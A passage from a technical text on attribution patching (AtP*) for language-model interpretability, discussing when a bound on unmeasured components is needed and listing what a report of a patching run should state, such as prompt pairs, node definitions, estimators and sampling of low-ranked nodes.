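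The AtP\* paper treats the bound as optional when false negatives are tolerable, but it is needed to claim that an analysis found every important component. The paper's recommendations are based mainly on noising experiments with focused prompts and next-token loss. AtP\* appeared to perform worse under denoising, so a denoising run needs a larger sample of low-ranked nodes.

### What to report

A reader needs to know which nodes somebody measured and which have only an estimate. The report of a run should therefore give the following:

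- the prompt pairs, the direction of patching, the metric and its total change between the prompts
- the definition of a node, including whether a shared key counts once or once per query head
- the estimator, and any caps, sinks or other changes to the softmax that the recomputation includes
- the number of nodes in the ranking and how many of the top ones the researcher measured
- the number of lower-ranked nodes measured, how the researcher chose them, and the largest effect among them
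- the bound on the rest, if there is one, with its confidence level, the number of runs and the value of $p$

The other numbers should be judged against the total change in the metric between the prompts. A bound of 0.3 is reassuring if that change is 10, but not if it is 0.5. A query or key that has only a low estimate should be reported as unmeasured, not as having no effect.
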